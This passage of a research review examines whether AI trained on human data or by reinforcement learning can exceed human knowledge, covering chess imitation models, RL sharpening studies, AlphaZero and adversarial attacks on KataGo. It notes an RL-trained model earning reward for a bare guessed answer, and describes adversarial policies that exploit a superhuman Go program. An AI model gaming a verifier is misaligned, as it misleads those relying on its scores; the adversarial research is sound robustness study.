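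| Temperature | Right when errors are scattered | Right when players share an error | Right on the mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 25% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 11% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.6% | 70% |

Lowering the temperature cannot raise the mixed score above 70%, because the right move is the most common one in only 70% of the positions. In the extreme case, where everybody shares a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, averaging cannot remove the error.

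Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on about a billion chess games that people had played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. For each model they kept only games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with 50 million weights to predict the next character in a game's written record. They gave the models no board, rules or player ratings. To rate the models, they had them play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three strengths. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

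At τ = 0.001, the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on games by players rated up to 1300 both played at about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should take about 95% of the points from one rated 1000, so the first model was much stronger than the best players it learned from. Most of the gain came from much better moves in a small share of positions, as one would expect if weak players lose through occasional blunders that most others would avoid. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues link such failures to a lack of diversity in the training data.

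The result is evidence that a model trained by imitation can outplay everyone it imitates, but only at a modest level of play. Lichess gives newcomers a rating of 1500, and none of the models went much past it. Averaging may stop helping around that level, or small networks that play without seeing the board may be unable to get much further. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show that pooling the games of grandmasters would produce something better than a grandmaster, because strong players may make fewer scattered errors and have more of their remaining errors in common.

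Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to the removal of human errors. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a 2025 follow-up by Abreu and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, adds that a model might learn which expert suits a question, or generalise beyond the skills of any one expert. They studied this with simulated experts who each knew part of a set of made-up facts, and again found that diversity among the experts helped.

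On a single question, averaging can only return an answer that many people would give, so by Li and Liu's definition it is elicitation. But over a long series of steps, averaging can produce something nobody has produced. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and 90% of mathematicians would get each step right, with different people making mistakes at different steps. A mathematician who never checked their work would finish the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. A model that takes the most common step each time would finish it on every attempt. The proof would be novel and good, even though the model used no verifier and did not rely on chance.

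A model that follows the majority of its authors can exceed them only if the most common step is right at every point. DeepMind estimated that a human player had about a one in 10,000 chance of choosing AlphaGo's move 37, so a model that followed the majority of human players would never play it.

### Unread evidence and models with a cutoff date

People have not worked out everything their data imply, so Silver and Sutton's claim that existing data cannot capture new insights is too broad. By 1859 astronomers had described a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not explain. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for it. Somebody had to observe Mercury, as Silver and Sutton would insist, but the observations were in print for more than fifty years before anyone explained them.

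One way to test how much a model could get from such evidence is to train it only on text from before a certain date and ask it to make discoveries that came later. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a cutoff of 1911, to see whether the model arrives at general relativity. The choice of discovery matters. A model with a cutoff of 1940 could not be expected to work out the structure of DNA, because the X-ray images that Watson and Crick relied on came later.

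In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan and colleagues tested whether a small model trained on scientific abstracts could identify materials that researchers would later study as thermoelectrics, which turn heat into electricity. They trained it on about 3.3 million abstracts, and it learned to represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. They then ranked materials by how close their names' lists were to the list for "thermoelectric". To check the predictions against later research, they retrained the model on abstracts published before each of a series of cutoff years. On average, the top 50 materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics were about eight times as likely to be studied for that purpose within five years as randomly chosen unstudied ones.

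Without a laboratory or a verifier, the model found connections that researchers had not yet published. But the score counts materials that researchers went on to study, including any that turned out to be useless, so a model could do well by predicting what chemists would find interesting.

Large language models with cutoff dates exist too. Researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere have trained a family of them, called Ranke-4B, on about 80 billion tokens of historical text each, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. They built the models to study the past. If such a model were used to test for discovery, later knowledge in its training text could contaminate the result. Libraries misdate scanned books, and new editions of old works come with modern introductions and footnotes. If one token in 10,000 came from after the cutoff, a corpus of 80 billion tokens would contain eight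 million of them, or about sixty long books. One textbook on relativity might be enough to spoil Hassabis's test.

Later knowledge can also leak in after pretraining. Developers may use examples from a modern model to teach the model to answer questions, and an experimenter who asks whether gravity might be the curvature of space and time reveals most of the answer. Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1911 is worse, because its weights contain a century of later physics.

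The only error contamination can produce is a false success, so a success needs a thorough search for leaks. A historical model may fail simply because it is a poor model. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, almost 200 times as many as each Zurich model had. For now, experiments with cutoff dates support the claim that text contains unnoticed connections. It is much harder to say whether a model could reach something like relativity from text alone.

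A model also cannot learn from data that has been discarded. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports that the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad worries her field may be throwing away data that contains major discoveries, because the Large Hadron Collider at CERN produces far more than people and current software can handle.

### What pretraining can add

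Pretraining can plausibly make a model more reliable than any person whose writing it learned from, where the right answer is common and wrong answers vary. It can also give the model a wider range than any one author has, and let it find connections between papers that no single person has read together. These connections are most likely in fields like materials science, which have an enormous literature and many similar cases.

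A model trained on human text cannot supply facts that its sources neither record nor imply. A frozen model also becomes outdated. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations need continual updating. Errors that human authors share are harder to classify, because a model that repeats them may still hold the truth as latent knowledge.

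Sutton's argument is strongest for unusual ideas. Roberta Raileanu, in *Superhuman Scientific Discovery*, an invited talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, says that current systems are good at varying and combining existing ideas but struggle to make meaningful conceptual leaps. Those systems have usually had reinforcement learning as well, so pretraining alone cannot explain the weakness. Still, a leap is by definition something few authors would have written, so sampling at a low temperature suppresses it, while a higher temperature lets it through along with many more bad ideas. The model's probabilities cannot distinguish a brilliant answer from an equally rare foolish one, so the model needs a signal other than how often people write things.

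## Whether reinforcement learning on outcomes adds ability or sharpens it

A verifier supplies such a signal, because it accepts any correct answer, even one that people would rarely write. But it can only score answers that the model produces, and at the start of reinforcement learning the model produces what it learned in pretraining. Training on outcomes may therefore only make the base model's good answers more frequent, which researchers call *sharpening*. In that case, any superhuman knowledge in the trained model would have come from pretraining. Researchers have tested this by comparing base models with their trained versions and have reached opposite conclusions.

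### Why a solution that never appears earns no reward

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, often eight, and a verifier gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. The software then computes each attempt's *advantage*, which compares it with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε).

Here r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Finally, the software moves the model's weights in the direction

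Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

where ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction that most increases the probability of attempt yᵢ at problem x. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and attempts with a negative one become less likely. The updated model then tries the next problem.

If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +2.65 and the others −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problems a model most needs to learn from are the ones it is most likely to get wrong on every attempt.

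Developers partly make up for this by returning to the same problems many times. For *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2,000 hard mathematics problems, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each. Over 450 steps, that is about 460,000 attempts, or 230 per problem. If each attempt has a fixed one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a solution, all 230 will miss it 79% of the time.

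Game-playing programs seem to escape this limit, since AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, improved far beyond its starting point. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to language having vastly more possible actions than Go. A language model without pretraining would almost never find a correct solution, so it needs pretraining to get any reward. But attempts that stray far from what it learned in pretraining are usually nonsense and get no reward, so reinforcement learning keeps returning to familiar kinds of solution.

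Rare successes can also do harm, because training reinforces a lone success most strongly. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports experiments that sorted training problems by how often the base model solved them in eight attempts. Problems of medium difficulty gave the largest gains, and leaving out the hardest ones worked better than training on everything. Of the models trained on a single hard problem, some improved on other problems and many got much worse. Some of the rewarded attempts were lucky. For one geometry problem, the model wrote only the number 40, and the verifier accepted it.

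### The evidence for sharpening

Most later papers respond to a comparison made by Yue and colleagues. They compared openly available models, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen family, with versions trained further with reinforcement learning, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem from each model. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then moved ahead once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same on programming problems and on geometry problems with images, although the starting models there had already had some fine-tuning.

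The lines cross like this when training makes success more uneven across problems. A base model with a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems would solve about five with one attempt each and practically all of them with 256. If training raised the chance to 100% on 60 problems and lowered it to zero on the other 40, the trained model would solve 60 however many attempts it got. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this, where training raised the success rate on many problems to nearly 100% but also increased the number that the model never solved.

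Their own training run on the 2,000 problems, with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, shows how the two measures drifted apart:

| Training steps | pass@1, practice problems | pass@256, practice problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

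Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the practice problems but by only three on new problems, so most of the later gain did not carry over. The loss at 256 attempts is small and depends on the training method. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, whose pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model. On an easier benchmark, MATH-500, all six scored slightly higher than the base model. The evidence that this training failed to expand the set of problems the model could solve is therefore stronger than the evidence that it shrank that set.

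They also listed which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one the base model missed.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average penalty per token, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, which they take to mean that the base model was highly likely to write them. They used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. The average can also hide a few improbable tokens. In a 6,000-token answer,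 five tokens that each have a probability of one in a thousand raise the perplexity by a total of about 0.6%, but the chance that the base model generates all five is one in a thousand trillion.

#### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, it should be possible to get the same result by sampling differently. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by drawing answers in proportion to

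p(y)^α,

where p(y) is the probability the base model gives to the whole answer y, and α is greater than 1. This differs from lowering the temperature in the usual way, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model can write three answers: "ab" with probability 0.4, and "ba" and "bb" with 0.3 each. With α = 2, their weights are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, so "ab" appears 47% of the time. At the matching temperature of 0.5, the software sharpens the first token by itself. The weight of "a" is 0.4² = 0.16 and that of "b" is 0.6² = 0.36, so "ab" appears only 31% of the time. Token-by-token sharpening favours an opening that leads to several middling answers over one that leads to a single good answer.

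There are too many possible answers to compute the weight of each, so Karan and Du approximate. They start with one answer, pick a random point in it and have a model rewrite everything after that point. The new version replaces the old one if it is more probable, and only occasionally if it is less probable. When the base model itself writes the revisions and α = 4, a version half as probable replaces the old one one time in eight. The method uses no verifier. Karan and Du report that it nearly matched models trained with GRPO on MATH-500, and that it outperformed those models on some tasks outside the subject they were trained on, such as programming.

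Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, later tested the same method on three newer base models, with much less favourable results. On MATH-500 it added only 2.4 to 3.5 points and still scored eight to twelve points below reinforcement learning. For a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the scores were 71.1% with ordinary sampling, 73.5% with Karan and Du's method and 84.4% after reinforcement learning. On the harder AIME problems the method gave no consistent gain. The share of AIME answers that broke off without a result rose from 12% to 22%, so the method may have trouble with long solutions. Like sampling at a low temperature, it can't favour a correct answer over a wrong one to which the model assigns a higher probability.

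#### A few words and a few decisions

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also looked for where training made a difference by running the base and trained models side by side on 120 AIME problems. They used the trained model's next token wherever the two models preferred different ones, and the base model's everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combination was right 18.4% of the time, against 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one. The combination therefore recovered about 90% of the gain from training.

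They call these "a few decisions", but the answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 decisions per answer, and the base model needed a trained model to make them. When it kept the trained model's first word but used the token it ranked highest itself at the later points of disagreement, it was right 14.7% of the time, which is about half of the gain. The experiment shows that the difference between the models is concentrated in a small share of tokens, but not that the base model would have found the right choices unaided.

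Most of that half came from the first word. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". When the experimenters made the base model begin with that word and let it write the rest, its accuracy rose to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the full gain.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found an even larger effect. They made every answer by Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, begin with the same two tokens, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay". This raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had increased the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The cue also led to longer answers, but length explains only part of the effect, since the cue still helped when the experimenters cut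 the answers to equal lengths.

The two papers disagree about how much the opening accounts for. Wang, Dravid and colleagues compared their Qwen model with a version trained on MATH, a relatively easy set of problems, and allowed almost 32,000 tokens per answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained on harder problems and allowed 8,192. Either difference could make an opening look more powerful in the first paper, since easier training problems could produce a weaker trained model for comparison and a higher token limit gives the base model more room to answer.

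#### Most of an early gain can be formatting

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined the internal activity of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights at 13 points during 600 training steps. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, many of which correspond to something a person can name. They trained a single autoencoder on the activity from all 13 points so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. The features that grew responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. Features for the people, objects and units in a problem shrank. About 86% of the growth happened in the first 50 steps.

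Du and colleagues then added the grown features to the untrained model's activity, and its score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. These scores count only correct answers inside the right marker. When correct answers in any format were counted, the untrained model already scored 27.5% and the trained model 30.8%. In this short run, the model mostly learned to put its answers in the form the verifier accepts.

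Du and colleagues ran a separate test with another 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training had turned 29 of the model's wrong answers into right ones. When Du and colleagues asked the base model each of those 29 questions 64 times, it got every one right at least once. The questions were not difficult for it, since it was right on 23.5% of single attempts. Because the sample was only 29 problems, the base model could still be unable to solve as many as about 10% of such problems.

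On GSM8K, the base model scored 74.8% when given a few worked examples in the prompt, nearly matching the trained model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, the examples raised the base model's score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%. Prompting therefore accounts for much less of the gain on harder problems.

### The evidence for new ability

The best evidence that reinforcement learning adds ability comes from problems with several steps. For *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) invented four systems of rules that could not have appeared in the models' pretraining data. One represents journeys along a line as numbers in base 7, with the letters a to g as digits. "Forward ad" plus "back ef" means 3 − 33, so the answer is −30, or "back ec". They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models for 100 training steps on single operations only, then tested them on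 800 problems that chained two to five operations. Of the problems the models had failed in all 128 attempts before training, they now solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was 60%.

Training rewarded only one-step solutions, so the usual objection about unsampled solutions doesn't apply. The chance of solving a longer problem is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If practice raises the success rate per step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Sharpening the individual steps therefore let the model solve problems that had been practically out of reach.

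How new this is depends on the number of samples. A problem with a 0.24% success rate gives no success in 128 attempts about 73% of the time, so this test would usually count it as unsolvable. With 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues drew for AIME, the same model would solve it 92% of the time. Some of the 22.6% may therefore have been rare rather than impossible. But success quickly becomes much rarer with lower step accuracy or longer chains. At 10% accuracy per step, a five-step chain succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, too rarely for most experimenters to see.

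Training also made the Llama and Gemma models lose some single operations they had already mastered, because the objective rewards average performance over all problems, without a safeguard for any one of them. Wang, Li and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why Yue's trained models fell behind when given many attempts.

Cai and colleagues tried to directly extend what a model can solve. They drew 256 answers to each training problem and chose 20 problems near the edge of the model's ability. The model needed more than 32 attempts to solve ten of them and failed all 256 attempts on the other ten. A stronger "teacher" model wrote worked solutions to the 20, and the model trained on these briefly before reinforcement learning. The researchers repeated the cycle three times with five models. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, compared with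 a fall of 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning.

The −0.5 is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings, on newer models as well as old ones. The 9.8 points can't be credited to outcome rewards alone, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model had failed to find. The result does suggest that very few examples may be needed. Sixty worked solutions over three rounds would hardly teach a subject, so reinforcement learning probably produced much of the gain once the model began finding solutions that could be rewarded.

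Longer training may also help without any teacher. In the study by Du and colleagues, progress had levelled off because the software was gradually shrinking its updates. With updates of constant size and 2,000 more steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 0.300 to 0.408. They describe the run as a continuation from the plateau but label the starting figures "base". Those figures resemble the untrained model's, so the gain may cover the whole of training. The proportions fit a test of 120 problems, which would make it an increase from 36 to 49. On a test that small, chance could account for a good part of the gain. Du and colleagues call it a genuine gain in reasoning, but it could still be sharpening, because they did not report sampling the starting model repeatedly on the additional problems solved after training.

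One change does look like more than formatting. In the trained model, a small set of features important for arithmetic stayed active throughout an answer, while in the base model they faded. Removing these features from the trained model cut its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. The base model already had the arithmetic features, but forcing them on recovered only 6 points of the 34-point gain from training.

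Du and colleagues also cite *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and others, for the claim that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in what they trained, for how long and on what.

| Study | Starting models | Training | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Mostly base models, 7 to 32 billion weights | Up to 450 steps in their own runs | Competition mathematics, code, geometry | Base models level or ahead at many attempts |
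| Du and colleagues | 1.5 billion weights | 600 steps, then 2,000 in a longer run | School and competition mathematics | 29 of 29 fixed problems already within reach |
| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | Mainly a 4-billion-weight base model | 460 steps | AIME | Trained model ahead at 16 attempts, 40% to 30% |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Up to 12 billion weights, mostly tuned to follow instructions | 100 steps on single operations | Chains of operations in invented systems | 22.6% of unsolved problems became solvable |
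| Cai and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion weights | Three rounds with a teacher | Competition mathematics | pass@256 up 9.8 points |

The studies probably reach different results mainly because their base models had seen different amounts of relevant material. Textbooks, forums and solution archives contain enormous amounts of competition and school mathematics. A model trained on them may have little left to gain except reliability, and experiments on such problems mostly find sharpening. Wang, Li and colleagues used rules that no text describes, and found new ability after only 100 steps.

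Base models have also changed. Wang, Dravid and colleagues traced the effect of "Okay" to *mid-training*, a late stage of pretraining on more carefully selected data. In Olmo's mid-training data, 83% of the artificially generated reasoning texts began with that word. To test the link, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and retrained the model. Answers that opened with "Chicken" were right 37.2% of the time on MATH-500, up from 2.4% with the unedited data.

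The base model had therefore learned to reason at length from text that another model had written. If that other model had been through reinforcement learning, some of the base model's ability came from the other model's practice on outcomes. Anyone comparing a recent base model with its version trained by reinforcement learning would attribute all of that ability to pretraining.

Easily guessed final answers also favour base models. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would guess the right one at least once 23% of the time with 256 attempts and 64% of the time with 1,024. Base models guess less evenly, but the base model almost certainly solved some of its 23 problems on AIME 2024 by luck.

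Yue and colleagues dealt with this by reading solutions. They first removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer with no working, which left 18 of the 30. Among the remaining problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model had sound reasoning for five of six and the trained model for four of six. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. The base model's rare successes therefore mostly came from sound reasoning. But the AIME sample is very small, and the programming results are stronger evidence because a program has to pass every test.

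In many of the remaining cases, the answer depends on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. At k = 1, almost every study finds that training helps. At k = 128, Wang, Li and colleagues find problems that only the trained model can solve, though with a larger k the base model would solve more of them. The right k depends on the purpose. For someone who wants an answer today and has no verifier, going from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in two is in practice a new ability. For someone asking where the knowledge came from, 10,000 attempts may be a reasonable number to check.

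The main weakness of the evidence on both sides is that it comes mostly from short runs on small models. Few of these experiments ran for more than a few hundred steps, and most used models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Yue and colleagues found that training with 32 attempts per problem instead of eight slightly improved the results at high k, but the base model still did better. They left open whether a model trained at much larger scale would eventually overtake it.

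### How far this carries to frontier models

Frontier developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning than any of these small studies cost, so the studies are poor evidence that reinforcement learning has a ceiling. They are better evidence that first-attempt accuracy can rise sharply with little new ability, since this happened repeatedly and with several algorithms.

Longer training could add ability because each round of updates improves the model that generates the next attempts. If a model gets each step of a 20-step proof right 70% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 1,250 tries, so most groups of eight attempts earn no reward. If practice on shorter problems raises that rate to 90%, the model completes the proof 12% of the time and starts to earn rewards for it. It can then work on longer proofs that it would almost never have completed at the start. Wang, Li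 and colleagues showed one round of this process. In Yue's runs, however, pass@256 drifted down as training went on, perhaps because the model kept practising on the same 2,000 problems instead of moving on to harder ones.

Frontier systems also train with tools and over many turns, which Yue and colleagues suggest as a way past the limit. A model that runs code or queries a database during a task can get information that was in neither its pretraining data nor its own samples. None of the experiments above tested this kind of training.

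The evidence from laboratories doesn't settle much. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, saw a pattern similar to Yue's in 2024 with a mathematics model, though Yue and colleagues note that it tested only one fine-tuned model on two benchmarks. In January 2025 the company reported that R1-Zero, a large base model trained directly by reinforcement learning on outcomes, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024. An average of 71% means that R1-Zero solved at least 22 of the 30 problems some of the time. Yue's far smaller base model solved 23 when given many attempts, though probably a few by luck, so the jump alone doesn't show that R1-Zero learned to solve any problem its base model couldn't solve with many attempts.

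A laboratory could test this properly by repeatedly sampling its base model on problems that its reinforcement-trained model solves reliably, and checking the reasoning as well as the answers. To show with 95% confidence that the base model succeeds less than once in 10,000 attempts, the laboratory would need about 30,000 failures in a row on each problem. Outsiders cannot run this test on the flagship systems of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because those companies do not publish the base models.

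## Self-play and knowledge derived from rules

Board games give a cleaner test of where knowledge comes from than language models do, because a game-playing program can start with no knowledge. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, explains that AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, first learned from databases of human games because nobody had found successful rules of thumb for Go. It then improved by playing against itself and beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. The match could not show whether AlphaGo had needed the human games.

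AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games in 2017. It started with random weights and the rules, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A similar network that DeepMind trained on human games predicted professionals' moves more accurately but played worse.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A search uses both to explore continuations and choose a move, and training adjusts the network to predict the winner and the search's choices. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the champion chess program, after four hours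 of training. During those hours 5,000 specialised processors were generating games, for a total of about 20,000 processor-hours.

AlphaZero played 100 games against each of three programs. It won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, won 90 and lost eight against the shogi champion Elmo, and won 60 and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Critics thought the fixed limit of one minute per move was unfair to Stockfish, but in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

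AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish, a program that was already far better than any human. By the usual rating formula, that is a lead of only about 100 rating points. The amount of search is better evidence of new knowledge. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero 80,000, so AlphaZero must have judged each position much better.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered each of the 12 most popular human chess openings and played it often at some stage of training. It later largely gave up some of them, including the French Defence. It also developed habits of its own, such as pushing the pawns at the edges of the board. AlphaGo Zero likewise discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, but ended up preferring previously unknown variations.

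### Why games suit this method

The rules of chess are exact and short, so a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world, and every finished game has an undisputed result. Language models working on mathematics problems have some of these advantages, but they lack an opponent of matching strength.

A language model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, but a bad chess player can learn by playing a copy of itself. Even if both copies move at random, some games produce a winner, and training can make the winner's moves more likely. A novice who beats a champion once in 1,000 games gets about 0.01 bits of information from each result, while a player who wins half the time gets one bit. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate, so the games never become hopeless or trivial.

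The rules of a game determine the best move in every position, so AlphaZero lacked only the computation to find it. Self-play supplied that computation and directed it at positions that good players reach.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Knowledge gained this way might be impossible to express in human terms. The best test of this so far is the grandmaster study by Schut and colleagues.

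They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity along the chosen line and z⁻ the activity along a rejected one. Many directions can satisfy this, so they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to involve few parts of the network. Such a direction is their candidate for a "concept", something AlphaZero's plan increases and the alternatives do not. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

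Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a concept only if activity from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than activity from human games could, and removed a further 27.1%.

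Four grandmasters worked on the remaining concepts. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and one between 2600 and 2700. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers and calculations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's answers, but the numbers are small. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the total 13 of 52 correct before and 24 of 52 after. The fourth player's gain would then be a single puzzle. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much they would have improved from practice alone. An answer counted as correct only if it agreed with AlphaZero's. Several times a grandmaster mentioned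 AlphaZero's move in written comments but chose another.

The examples suggest that the new knowledge is largely familiar ideas in unfamiliar combinations. In one position, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it to its natural square. Human players know this trick, but here it weakens the enemy king so that, several moves later, White can give up the queen for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. A player who studied another concept, preferring space to material, did not learn it. The player found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, though not the whole plan behind it, and missed the move in a later one.

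Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge is not beyond human grasp, but their evidence supports this for only some of it. Their method finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network, and its first filter discards any concept that another network cannot learn from examples, so the grandmasters may never have been shown the concepts that are hardest to convey. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, and they learned from worked positions without any explanation in words. A club player might have learned nothing from the same puzzles.

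### What self-play leaves out

Programs trained by self-play can also fail to learn things that amateurs know. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by an AlphaZero-style method and is far better than any professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

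The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which lost the game under the scoring rules in use. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but a ban on premature passing stopped it completely. The next adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

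This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate KataGo is well beyond the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary plays badly against other opponents and loses to amateurs. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer.

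KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary stopped winning, but it began winning again after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and a tougher one, in which adversary and defender took turns improving for nine rounds.

| KataGo version | Positions examined per move | Best cyclic adversary's win rate |
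|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences made attacks harder but did not stop them. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat the nine-round version 81% of the time when that version examined 512 positions per move. Another beat the December 2023 version with a new tactic that did not involve rings.

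Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo's type of network was to blame by replacing it with a transformer. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates the new program just short of superhuman, but the same attack beat it. That leaves self-play as a likely cause. Both copies in self-play have the same weaknesses, so if neither can attack a ring, neither loses by building one. In theory, idealised self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training covers only a tiny part of the game.

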